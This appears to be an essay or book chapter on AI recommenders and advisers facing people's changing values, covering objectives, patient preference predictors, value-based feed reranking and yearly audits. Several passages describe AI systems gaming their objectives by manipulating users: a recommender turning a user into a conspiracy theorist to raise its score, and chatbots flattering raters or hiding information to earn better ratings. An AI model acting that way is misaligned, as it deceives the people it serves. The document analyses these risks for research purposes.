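In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew treats the problem much like a group decision, arguing that a person should choose by a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. Selves who have more in common with the present one can get more weight, and a past self can earn some weight by making sacrifices that benefit the present one. A younger self who went without a decent income for ten years to write therefore has a better claim on his older self than one who only daydreamed about poetry.

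No single self can dictate to the others, which is the method's main attraction. But much depends on the weights. Take the system that can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Over ten steps, the original Bob scores constant conspiracy theories at −1,000 and the changed Bob scores them at 1,000. If the original Bob has weight w, the average is

−1,000w + 1,000(1−w) = 1,000 − 2,000w

If the system leaves Bob alone, only the original Bob ever exists, and he scores the ten steps at 100. The system will therefore change him unless w is more than 0.45. If each step had equal weight, the original Bob would get a weight of 0.1, because he lasts for only one of the ten.

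Giving more weight to selves who resemble the present Bob would protect him from a sudden change. It would protect him less from a gradual one if the system recalculated the weights every month, because the present Bob would already have changed slightly each time. The calculation also assumes that both Bobs score on the same scale. If the Bob who becomes a conspiracy theorist just expresses himself more strongly, his 100 may not represent ten times as much benefit as the original Bob's 10.

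### Values that do not depend on preferences

A person's preferences can seem wrong even when their earlier and later selves agree on them. *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. Suppose a girl's school has no physics teacher, and she comes to think that physics is dull. A careers app asks what interests her and recommends other subjects. She is content with its advice at sixteen and at forty, so we won't find a problem however we weigh her earlier and later values. The record of her choices won't reveal one either, because it shows only what she chose from the courses on offer.

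One response is to judge her life by things that are good for people whether or not they want them, such as knowledge, health and friendship. Philosophers call this an objective list theory of wellbeing. Unlike the scores alone, it can also distinguish Bob's case from that of tired Diana and her trainer, because exercise is good for Diana and false beliefs are bad for Bob.

The difficulty is deciding who writes the list. A designer who thinks everyone needs a demanding career might treat a contented gardener as a victim of her circumstances. Adapting can also be wise. A pianist who loses the use of a hand and learns to love teaching has adapted to what is possible, and few people would say her new preference doesn't count.

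Elster relies less on a list and more on how the preference arose. The fox changes his mind without noticing, whereas a person can deliberately shape her desires to fit her situation. Elster thinks the first process tends to make people belittle what they can't have, and the second tends to make them appreciate what they can. The pianist came to appreciate teaching more without deciding that concerts were worthless. To test the girl's preference, the school could hire a physics teacher and see whether she still finds the subject dull after a term.

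### Eight objectives for a machine

Engineers who want a system to follow one of these answers must express it as an objective. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives, using their model of a person whose reward function can change.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The system gains by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
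| Final reward | The person's at the end | The system gains from any change that ends in approval |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The system locks in old values |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each moment without the system | The system can't help people develop beyond that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must leave the development of her values as it would have been | The system often can't do anything useful |
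| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Clickbait still pays |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version, each of which has a veto | The vetoes often leave only inaction |

Final reward gives the system even more incentive to change people than real-time reward does. Under real-time reward, changing Bob raises the reward only if the system plans at least three steps ahead. Under final reward, one step is enough, because Bob at the end scores the conspiracy theories at 100, against 10 for being left alone. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge an answer after reading it, so the chatbot can earn better ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

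Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by allowing for the ways people change on their own. But Diana would have stayed tired without her trainer, so the objective scores every nudge as tired Diana would, and the trainer never nudges her. The objective can also permit harm. Without an assistant, Derek would have kept his ambition to be a poet, so an assistant that follows this objective still pushes him into a life he comes to hate. A privileged reward function can fail in the same way if the designers decide that Derek's ambition is his correct value.

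The constrained objective protects both Bob and Derek, but it also forbids Diana's nudge and would forbid a therapist or teacher from changing what someone cares about. In most of the paper's examples, it allows the system only to do nothing.

ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") allows the system to change someone if every version of the person finds the result at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. A tutor's correction might pass if the pupil would welcome it both before and after learning from it. But tired Diana would veto her trainer's nudges, just as the original Bob would veto the conspiracy theories, so this rule also fails to distinguish the two cases.

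Several of these objectives also require engineers to know what would happen if the system did nothing. That is fairly clear for a trainer who can stay silent, but a feed has to show posts in some order, and even chronological order affects what people see, as it did in Meta's 2020 experiments.

Carroll and colleagues use simple examples to show that each of the eight objectives fails in at least one case. They don't prove that no better objective exists, or that each objective would fail in a particular product. They also point out that people often manage to help friends whose values are changing, without a theory of which self to serve, so machines may be able to make acceptable compromises even if no objective is best in every case.

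### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

When a patient can no longer decide, other people have to choose which version of the patient to follow. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) opens with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped, depriving her brain of oxygen. Six months later, doctors diagnose a persistent vegetative state. She depends on artificial nutrition and hydration and left no instructions. Her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want to continue.

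In many countries, S's family should try to make the decision she would have made, a standard known as substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that this is the right choice. A predictor can help only with the factual question.

Relatives often get that answer wrong. Earp and colleagues say that relatives do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. That may understate their accuracy, because a 2006 systematic review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, which Earp and colleagues cite, put it at 68% overall. Even at that rate, relatives would be wrong in about one decision in three, and many find the responsibility very distressing.

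Annette Rid and David Wendler had proposed predicting a patient's choice from a large survey of other people. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* lists traits the prediction might use, including age, gender, education and religion. Critics objected that S's treatment should depend on her own values, not on what most women her age want. Earp and colleagues therefore propose the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, a language model further trained on S's emails, posts, medical records and, ideally, answers to questions about treatment. It would estimate what she would choose, how certain she would be, and how much she would want her family to decide.

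Early results are encouraging but limited. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Starke and colleagues built a prototype with somewhat different methods and reached an average accuracy of up to 70.6%. This is close to the review's figure for relatives, but the two figures come from different studies, so they can't establish whether the prototype or relatives predict better. In another study, language models used interviews with 1,052 people to predict their answers to a general social survey. The predictions matched participants' answers about 85% as well as participants matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. However, few of the survey questions resembled a decision about life support.

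Some critics say that a machine can't respect S's autonomy because it can't appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of relatives. If S had told her husband last month that she would never want a feeding tube, doctors would listen to him even if he didn't understand why. Another objection is that S might not have wanted anyone to infer her wishes from her posts. Under the proposal, people would be asked in advance, but that doesn't help with patients who were never asked.

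Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if S's records contain evidence of what she would want, her family would do better to read it. If they don't, the model will still produce an answer based on patterns in other people's text, and her family may mistake it for her own view. Training also removes the date and setting of each remark, so a joke from ten years ago can count as much as a serious conversation last month. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would find S's relevant statements and show them word for word, with their dates and sources.

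The point about dates is especially serious for value drift, because a family can't allow for a change in S's values if the tool doesn't show when she said each thing. The dilemma is less decisive, because even if S never mentioned feeding tubes, hundreds of small remarks about independence, faith and pain could together suggest an answer that no single remark contains. Researchers can test whether a model can combine such remarks reliably.

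However, they can test it only indirectly, usually by asking healthy people about imaginary illnesses and checking whether the predictor matches their answers. A patient who recovers may not be a better judge because, as Earp and colleagues note, the illness may have transformed her, so her view may differ from the one she held before. They also now say that a P4 should aim at a patient's deeper values instead of her likely choice. For example, someone with a morbid fear of needles might have refused a drip that her own values favoured. This aim is reasonable, but the correct prediction would then sometimes differ from the patient's stated choice, and the usual test would count that as an error.

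### Margo's two sets of interests

As far as her doctors can tell, S has no wishes now, so nothing obviously competes with her past values. People with dementia may still have wishes. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had known. She enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches and her books, although she jumped about in them. Dworkin imagines that, before her illness, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening condition if she developed dementia. Suppose she then catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

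Dworkin would respect the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so her earlier view still stands. She has lost the ability to reconsider it, unlike the Russian nobleman, who reconsidered his view and changed his mind.

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, disagrees. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that few people plan their lives as a coherent story, and that healthy people often know little about what living with dementia would be like. Margo may also have so little psychological connection with the woman who signed the document that it is unclear why that woman should decide for her. Margo enjoys her life now, and Dresser thinks doctors should protect it.

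A P4 would extend Dworkin's position to people who never signed anything. That makes the position harder to defend, because a prediction from old emails is not a deliberate commitment like Margo's imaginary document. If Dresser is right, even a perfectly accurate prediction could be the wrong basis for a decision. Earp and colleagues leave some room for her view, saying that an incapacitated patient's current attitudes may deserve consideration in their own right.

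### Legitimate and illegitimate change

A system that respects some changes in values and resists others needs a way to tell them apart. The person's approval afterwards is a poor test, because Bob approves once his values have changed. It helps to ask how the change happened. A change seems more legitimate if the person took part in it, had accurate information and could have stopped or reversed it. The music student meets these conditions, but Bob doesn't, because the system acted against his wishes in order to get a higher score.

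The earlier person's meta-preferences matter too. Tired Diana may dislike each nudge but wish that she enjoyed exercise. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express such a wish, because each reward function scores actions, not changes from one reward function to another. If Diana had this wish and Bob had no wish to become a conspiracy theorist, a model that could express such wishes could distinguish the two cases without an objective list.

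*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) uses wishes of this kind to explain how recommenders affect authenticity. For Brown, being authentic means partly acting on desires one endorses and partly knowing oneself well enough to tell which those are. In one example, a lawyer chose her career to please her parents but really wants to paint. A recommender that learns from her clicks will treat her as a lawyer and frustrate the wish she endorses.

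But Brown also thinks recommendations can help people question who they are. If painting videos start to appear in the lawyer's feed, she may wonder why, and realise how often she has lingered over them. For this to help, she needs to know why the videos were recommended. If they appeared only because other women her age watch them, she could draw a false conclusion about herself.

Lang considers an AI adviser that would talk to users about such questions. It would keep one model of the user as she is and another of the person she hopes to become, and give advice that brings her closer to being that person. Suppose a user who had aspired to be a vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat a generous host has cooked. The adviser reminds her of her aspiration, and she replies that she doesn't hold it. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may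 be making an excuse. If the adviser always accepts her latest statement, it will indulge excuses, but if it never does, it will hold her to values she has given up. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem.

Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. The adviser asks what has changed and explains its own doubts, and it expects a fuller explanation for a large, sudden change than for a small one. If the user feels that she has betrayed herself, that is some evidence that she still holds the old value, but Lang uses the example of Huckleberry Finn to show that it isn't proof. Huck acts better than his principles when he helps Jim escape from slavery, but he feels guilty because those principles reflect the values of a slave-owning society.

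This is a philosophical proposal, and Lang reports no trials. It somewhat favours old values, because the adviser leaves its models unchanged when the evidence is unclear. People who can't easily put their reasons into words would find it hardest to get the adviser to accept a real change. Lang also recognises the risk that users will believe what the adviser tells them about themselves and then grow to fit the description.

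### Who decides when people disagree

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person's preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant, partly because they change and vary with context. People construct preferences from their reasons and values, which a list of preferences leaves out. The paper proposes that an assistant should instead meet the standards of its role, as a good human assistant would. A good assistant would probably remind Alice of her instruction, ask what had changed and then, if she had thought it through, order the food.

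The standards of a role are open to dispute, and the people affected may not share Alice's values or one another's. Suppose a country is divided over assisted dying and millions of its people ask the same chatbot medical questions. Averaging their preferences might produce a middle position that hardly anyone holds. Following the majority would give everyone else an adviser that argues against their deepest convictions.

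Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people affected by each kind of system should negotiate its standards, and that different systems can serve different purposes. People who disagree about assisted dying might still agree that a medical chatbot should describe the law accurately and shouldn't try to change a patient's mind without telling her. A religious charity could also offer an adviser that openly follows the charity's teaching. Nobody would have to settle which view of assisted dying is correct before building either system.

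This works less well where everyone has to live under one rule. A state can't set one bail threshold for people who prize liberty and another for people who fear crime. A legislature can choose a single threshold, and it has the authority to do so even if it chooses wrongly, because the losing side gets a vote and another chance later. But in the hiring firm, the managers choose the standard and the applicants have no vote. A negotiation between only managers and engineers would also leave the applicants out.

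Agreed standards also become outdated. If the people affected by a medical chatbot agreed on its rules this year, those rules would reflect ten-year-old opinions by 2036. Some of those people would have changed their minds, and some of the chatbot's users would have been children when the others agreed on the rules.

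## Designs that keep recommendations closer to present values

After designers decide whose values a recommender should follow, they still have to find out what those people value now and notice when it changes. Giving recent data more weight shortens the lag but doesn't close the gap between the proxy and what people value, because a click today is no better evidence of a person's current values than a click last year was of their values then. Most remedies therefore start by collecting a different kind of evidence.

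### Asking people about what they saw

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) compiles what platform staff and researchers knew about these signals. It draws on a one-day workshop, whose 18 participants included representatives of seven large platforms, and on public sources, including leaked Facebook documents.

In an item survey, a platform asks a small random sample of users about a single post, for example whether it was worth their time. Few people answer about any one post, so engineers train a model to predict how everyone else would answer and include the prediction in the ranking score. Suppose the score is the chance of a click plus half the chance of a "worth my time" answer. A video with chances of 30% and 40% scores 0.50. One with chances of 20% and 70% scores 0.55 and ranks higher, though it would rank lower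 on clicks alone. Five of the seven platforms said they already used surveys in this way.

Predictions of users' survey answers are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. With that correlation, a post whose predicted answer is two standard deviations above average will, on average, receive an actual answer only 0.4 standard deviations above average. Even so, when Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

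Survey answers are proxies too. Workshop participants found that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" could get different answers. Nearly everything passes as worth someone's time, which may be why YouTube once used a five-point scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms can also try out wordings until they find an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

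Surveys are still useful even though the objection is right, because survey answers and clicks have different sources of error. A post that does well on both is less likely to rank highly because of impulsive clicks or a badly worded question than a post that does well on only one.

Some platforms also look at who engages with an item. A 2020 Facebook study found that comments with politically mixed audiences tended to be of much higher quality than those with uniform audiences. This signal takes no extra effort to collect, but it favours whatever a divided public can agree on, which may not include a minority's best arguments.

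Broader questions, such as how satisfied people are with their lives, have helped little with ranking. Changes to a feed typically shift the answers by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which is too little for most experiments to detect.

### Training classifiers on value labels

A platform can also pay people to label items for some quality, then train a classifier to label the rest. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, found that many companies follow the same three steps. Designers first identify a concept, such as clickbait. They then collect labelled examples and train a model to recognise it. Finally, they adjust the recommender by adding the concept to its training target, favouring updates that improve the measure, or moving individual items up or down.

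To identify clickbait, companies first tried simpler measures, such as how long readers stayed on a page before returning to the list. These missed much of what people meant by "clickbait". Flipboard and Facebook switched to classifiers trained on human labels, which Stray and colleagues say work better than hand-designed measures alone.

Training a classifier narrows the proxy gap for one named concept at a time. The process takes months if not years and usually starts after a problem has become widespread, so the classifier often arrives late, and it then becomes outdated like any other record of past evaluations. Stray and colleagues also object that this approach favours the problems designers notice and the designers' own moral views.

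Labellers' own views also affect the labels. For *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 people each rated 30 posts from X for 19 basic values. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it agreed that it expressed concern for equality, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Across the posts, people agreed little with one another, and an off-the-shelf language model's ratings matched theirs even less.

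Epstein and colleagues then trained a model on these ratings and adjusted it to each person using a few of that person's own answers. The model's predictions matched a person's ratings better than other people's ratings did, with a rank correlation 66% higher. This partly answers the objection about labellers for personal feeds, but it doesn't help where one definition has to apply to everybody, as with a platform's rule against harassment.

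For shared decisions, the people affected can help set the target. Stray and colleagues describe a volunteer food delivery service whose drivers, donors, recipients and staff each built a model of how they would trade efficiency against equity. For each decision, the models ranked the options, and the rankings counted as votes. The researchers who ran the project reported that food was distributed more fairly and that participants thought the new system was fairer.

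### Reranking a feed by chosen values

In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) let users of X choose values for themselves. The researchers started with 145 values from six published lists, dropped those that nobody could identify in a single post, and merged those that often occurred together. This left 78 values, including "Wisdom" and "Adding humor".

Their browser extension collects about 70 posts from the user's feed, and a language model rates how strongly each post expresses each chosen value, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (strongly). The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. A post's score is

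score = Σ rating × weight

Suppose a user weights wisdom at 0.8, humour at 0.5 and spam at −1. A post with ratings of 2, 0 and 1 scores 1.6 + 0 − 1 = 0.6. A post with ratings of 1, 1 and 0 scores 1.3 and moves above it. The whole process takes five to ten seconds.

In a check on 12 of the values, the language model correctly identified whether a value was present 81% of the time, and its ratings were closer to the human average than a single rater's usually were. This is compatible with the disagreement Epstein and colleagues found, because a model's ratings can be close to the average and still differ from how a particular reader sees a post.

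Kolluri and colleagues tested the extension in 12 interviews and in an experiment with 257 people, who used it for ten minutes. Some had the full library and others had only one of the six lists. The average weight on "Equality" was 0.50 among people whose single list included it and 0.07 among people with the full library, perhaps because the full library let them choose narrower values such as tolerance. So what people appear to value depends partly on which values they are offered. Ten of the 12 interviewees preferred the full library, but neither study tested whether people were better off, or whether they would have chosen the same weights a month later.

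The extension also can't show posts that X's engagement-based ranking has left out. The library leaves out diversity of content, which is a property of a whole feed, not of a single post. The trustee who wanted to divide two grants equally had the same problem when asked about one grant at a time. The weights also become a record of past evaluations. If someone sets them once and never updates them, they will gradually stop matching her values as those values change.

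*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested reranking more strictly, using a preregistered experiment to see whether people could tell a feed ranked by a single value from X's usual feed. It reports that they could. This matters because users have no real choice of values if choosing one doesn't visibly change their feed.

The largest field test so far is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), in which 9,386 people used a browser extension for six months around the 2024 US election. The extension either changed what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X using one of five ranking algorithms or left the platforms' ranking in place. According to the paper's subtitle, the algorithms reduced polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". But they served goals that researchers considered good for society, and expert judges had selected some of the algorithms in a competition.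 The test is therefore evidence about whether a different ranking can work at scale, but not about whether it follows each user's values.

An institution can also rerank recommendations towards its own values. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does this for a news publisher. If sport makes up 30% of what a model would recommend and the editors want 15%, the method halves the probability of every sports article and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one.

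Kruse and colleagues tested the method on past data from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. Moving recommendations towards the editors' usual mix of categories slightly improved predictions of what readers would click, while giving every category an equal share generally made them worse. On the paper's measure of distance, the standard version brought readers' individual top-ten lists only about 10% closer to the editors' mix, and an older method brought them much closer. Nobody has yet reported how readers respond to the method over time, and the target reflects editors' values, which readers may not share.

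### Controls and the cost of steering

Tools like these depend on people using them, but on most platforms, according to Cunningham and colleagues, at most a few per cent of users change any ranking control besides following accounts. Defaults have a much larger effect. When people had to opt in to hiding "like" counts on a Meta platform, 0.72% did so, but when the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden.

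More people might use controls that accept requests in plain language. A viewer could type "fewer videos about dieting, more about cooking for one", a choice that a fixed menu is unlikely to offer. Meta introduced such a control for Instagram's short videos in December 2025. Called Your Algorithm, it lists the topics it has inferred and lets people add or remove some. A typed request can shorten the lag immediately because the person doesn't have to change her habits first. The workshop participants saw promise in these controls but doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences.

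User satisfaction is poor evidence that a control works. A 2022 survey of the field by Stray and colleagues cites research in which controls that did nothing made people more satisfied, and other research in which people did not notice large effects of controls that did work. The interviewees who felt in charge of their feeds with Alexandria had at least seen the order change. Still, designers should measure what a control does as well as how people feel about it.

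A control that few people use can still be useful, because their signals can train a model that serves everyone. On Facebook, negative reactions were about 0.5% as common as positive ones, but when engineers added a prediction of dislike to the ranking, the "worth your time" measure rose by 3.3% and the spread of viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. However, the people who use such controls may differ from other users, or may report posts to silence opponents. Some platforms therefore cap the influence of these signals.

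People who never open a settings menu can still try to steer their recommendations by scrolling past what they don't want. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how demanding this is for them. In his model, a user's reflective side decides whether to start on an item, and her impulsive side decides how long she stays. The system is designed to prolong her stays and infers what kind of user she is from the items she starts.

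One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose each calm session is worth 10 to her and each session with the singer is worth 8, and that the singer holds her for longer. If she plays along, she gets 8 every time. If she refuses once, she gets nothing now and 10 from then on. With a discount factor of γ for each later step, refusing is better if

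10γ/(1−γ) > 8/(1−γ)

which means that γ must exceed 0.8. Shirali turns this into an effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), so she has to look more than five steps ahead. In general, the horizon must be longer than

r(good) / (r(good) − r(tempting))

where r is the reward from each kind of item. If the singer were worth 9.5, she would have to look more than 20 steps ahead. A user with a shorter horizon ends up with what the system prefers, even though she could have steered it. The formula applies when other users' behaviour has made the tempting item the default, so that hers has to stand out.

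A small button that signals disinterest lowers the burden on the user, because she can listen to the singer sometimes and still signal what she wants. If pressing it lowers her utility by 1, and the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does, the horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. The model optimistically assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the system correctly interprets their strategy. It also assumes that a person's interests stay the same within a session. Someone whose interests change between sessions would have to steer the recommendations again.

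### What platforms may lose

A company that earns money from attention may reject these designs if they reduce it. Some evidence suggests the loss is temporary. Facebook removed certain quality measures, mainly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertising, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active overall than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by 0.5% within three weeks but had recovered and grown by three months.

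A company that judges every change by a two-week test will tend to reject changes whose benefits take longer to appear. In the model by Besbes and colleagues, a patient platform lost almost no engagement by trying niche items.

These examples come from companies' own accounts and internal documents, and companies have little reason to publicise quality measures that lost them money. Several platforms said that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers was associated with better long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this. Retention is also an imperfect sign of value, since people may return to an app out of habit. When serving people better reduces revenue, better measurement alone won't persuade a company to do it.

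### Asking for reasons

Surveys and sliders record what people want but rarely why. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the missing reasons are the most important information. A person might put career before relationships because she is ambitious or because she is giving in to pressure from others, and her choices and preference ranking would be the same in both cases.

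The "stack" is the chain of institutions above the user. Her wish for connection becomes an engagement figure for the recommender, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems and these institutions to change together, so that what people value is preserved at each step.

Proponents of thick models of value want systems to represent a person's values together with the reasons for them and their relations to other values. A system would record, for instance, that someone cares about health in order to be there for her children. When she requests health advice, it could then ask whether by health she means vitality or a longer life. Proponents reject two common ways of representing values. They argue that preferences mix values with impulses, fads and addictions, and that written principles, such as an instruction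 to a chatbot to be helpful, leave too much to the system's interpretation.

The moral graph is one way of collecting such reasons. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried it in 2024 with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, including how a chatbot should advise someone considering an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant and wrote a card describing what that person thought it wise to consider in such a case. Other participants saw pairs of cards and judged whether someone who moved from the first to the second would become wiser. Each card is a point in the graph, and each move that enough people endorse is an arrow. The advice follows the cards the arrows lead to.

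About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well. That judgment of the process doesn't show that the resulting advice was better. The chatbot's wording may also have influenced the cards, and the graph will become outdated unless people keep adding to it.

Recording the reasons behind evaluations should help most when circumstances change. A hiring firm that records "we reward quick calls because customers hate waiting" can see that the rule no longer makes sense once customers wait for a callback instead of on hold. The firm couldn't see this from a mark of 4.5 alone. A stated reason also preserves information that a forced choice discards, as do reports of indecision and the commitments in Chang's Parity Model.

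Someone still has to distinguish values from what are only tastes or addictions. Edelman and colleagues rely on distinctions that most people would recognise, and they leave open which values a person should hold. These distinctions will be easier to apply to compulsive scrolling than to religious obedience, which one observer may call a deep value and another may call pressure. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

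### Limiting a recommender's influence

A recommender that changed its users until they agreed with its recommendations could pass every check that relies on their opinions. Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes shifted with the recommendations they received, and propose estimating such shifts before a company releases a system.

Engineers first train a model on records of what people were shown and what they chose, so that it can infer a person's current tastes and predict how those tastes will change. They can then run a new recommender on simulated copies of real users and see how it would shift their tastes. They judge the result by comparing it with "safe shifts", changes that they have some reason to trust. One candidate is no change at all. Another is the change that random recommendations would produce, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

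The penalty is the difference between how much users value their choices according to their new tastes and how much they would have valued those choices according to the safe ones. Training a recommender on all three sets of tastes amounts to applying this penalty. In the simulation, the recommender trained this way did best by both safe standards but got less engagement than the other two recommenders.

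The penalty worked, but only on simulated users. The method assumes that engineers know how tastes lead to choices, and it must predict how users would react to lists of recommendations unlike any in the records. It is also deliberately cautious, so it would penalize an app for leading someone to love opera if neither her old tastes nor random recommendations would have led her to it.

In *Constructive Alignment* (January 2026), Kanwal and Tran propose allowing a system more influence over people's preferences, under certain conditions. They start from evidence that people form preferences partly through the tools they use, so any system will affect those preferences. They distinguish four layers of preference: momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments that make up a person's identity, and abstract values. The system would maximise an estimate of the person's wellbeing, but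 only in ways that satisfy certain constraints.

One constraint is inner coherence. At each step, the system measures how much the actions recommended by the four layers differ, and the total over time must stay below a limit. Another constraint, reflective endorsement, limits how much the person would object to the whole course of events, given her preferences at the end.

A recommender could satisfy either constraint by changing the user's values or beliefs. The man who watches clips until midnight thinks the hours are wasted, and an app could make him coherent by helping him stop or by persuading him that his evenings don't matter. The second constraint has the same weakness as the final reward in the previous section, since Bob endorses the conspiracy theories once he believes them. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on the distortion of beliefs, and preventing such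 cases would depend mostly on those limits. Their proposal is a sketch for others to develop, and a designer would still need ways to measure each quantity and reasons for each limit.

The sketch's distinction between what the algorithm chooses and how the interface presents it is already useful. Autoplay, for example, is a decision by designers, and they can switch it off without solving any of the harder problems.

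### Checking a consequential tool

Whatever design a firm picks, it needs to know whether the tool still matches its values. The hiring firm could check once a year by collecting fresh judgments on a fixed set of cases.

Before launching its hiring tool, the firm draws random pairs of past applications, including ones it rejected, and keeps them out of the training data. Each year, reviewers read the pairs under the current standard, without seeing the tool's scores, and say which applicant they would rather interview. They may also say they can't decide, and the firm counts those pairs separately. Pairs work better here than a yes or no for each applicant, because if the firm interviews only 5% of applicants, a tool that rejected everyone would agree with the reviewers 95% of the time.

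Suppose reviewers reach a decision on 200 pairs in both the first and the third year. The tool agrees with them on 168 pairs (84%) in the first year and 152 (76%) in the third. The standard error of the second figure is

√(0.76 × 0.24 / 200) ≈ 0.030

so the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way.

The firm can measure the fall more precisely, because the pairs are the same. Say that 24 pairs went from agreement to disagreement and 8 went the other way. The net change is 16 pairs, or 8 points, and its standard error is

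√(24 + 8 − 16²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.028

which puts the fall between about 3 and 13 points. With a new sample each year, the range would have been from almost nothing to 16.

If the firm has kept the original version of the tool for this test, the tool and the pairs are the same as before, so the fall must come from the reviewers. Random inconsistency would produce about as many changes in each direction, so a split of twenty-four to eight points to either a change in standards or a stricter set of reviewers. The firm can check whether the reviewers are stricter by asking some of the original ones to return. It should also include some reviewers who have never worked with the tool, in case its rankings have influenced the others' standards.

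The firm should set a threshold for withdrawing the tool before it sees any results, because afterwards the people who bought the tool will have reasons to explain away a bad result. If the threshold is 75% agreement, a tool whose true agreement is 78% would still have about a 13% chance of failing the test, and one whose true agreement is 72% would have about a 19% chance of passing. Using 800 pairs would halve the margin of error. Results for particular groups also need larger samples. If only 50 of the pairs include an applicant older than 50, the margin of error for those pairs is about 12 points.

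A fixed sample can't reveal problems with new kinds of applicants, or with phrases that people have since learned to copy, so the firm should add some recent pairs each year. The reviewers' judgments are also proxies, since reviewers see only an application. To find out whom the tool wrongly rejects, the firm could interview a few randomly chosen applicants regardless of their scores, hire the good ones and follow their work.

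The table sets out which part of the problem each design addresses.

| Design | What it can narrow | What it leaves open | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item surveys | Proxy gap, and lag if answers keep coming | Effects of wording, and wishes behind the answers | Platform experiments, often short |
| Classifiers trained on value labels | Proxy gap for one named concept | Labellers' and designers' views | Wide commercial use |
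| Reranking by chosen values | Proxy gap | Outdated settings, and items the platform left out | Short user studies; the six-month test used researchers' goals |
| User controls | Proxy gap and lag | Most people never use them | Low use, but some useful signals |
| Reasons and moral graphs | Proxy gap, including in new situations | Which reasons count, and when to ask again | One trial with 500 people; otherwise mostly theory |
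| Penalties on preference shifts | Unwanted induced change | Also discourages welcome change | Simulation only |
| Constructive Alignment | Unwanted induced change | How to measure and set its limits | Proposal only |
| Yearly check with fresh judgments | Detects lag and part of the proxy gap, but repairs neither | Mistakes that reviewers share with the tool | Standard statistics, with hypothetical figures here |

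## Rules for using recommendations in consequential decisions

A yearly check protects applicants only if the firm runs it and acts on a bad result. A firm may skip the check to save money, and the applicants it rejected are unlikely to find out. Some critics want the law to go further and stop institutions from basing consequential decisions on predictions. Others would require a person to make each decision, using predictions only as advice, or would allow wider use with testing, appeals and expiry dates.

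### Should institutions use predictions at all?

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue for a presumption against predictive optimization. They use the term for systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. The hiring tool fits this definition because it predicts the mark an applicant would get after a year. A program that imitates past selectors, like the one at St George's, doesn't fit, though they don't defend such programs either.

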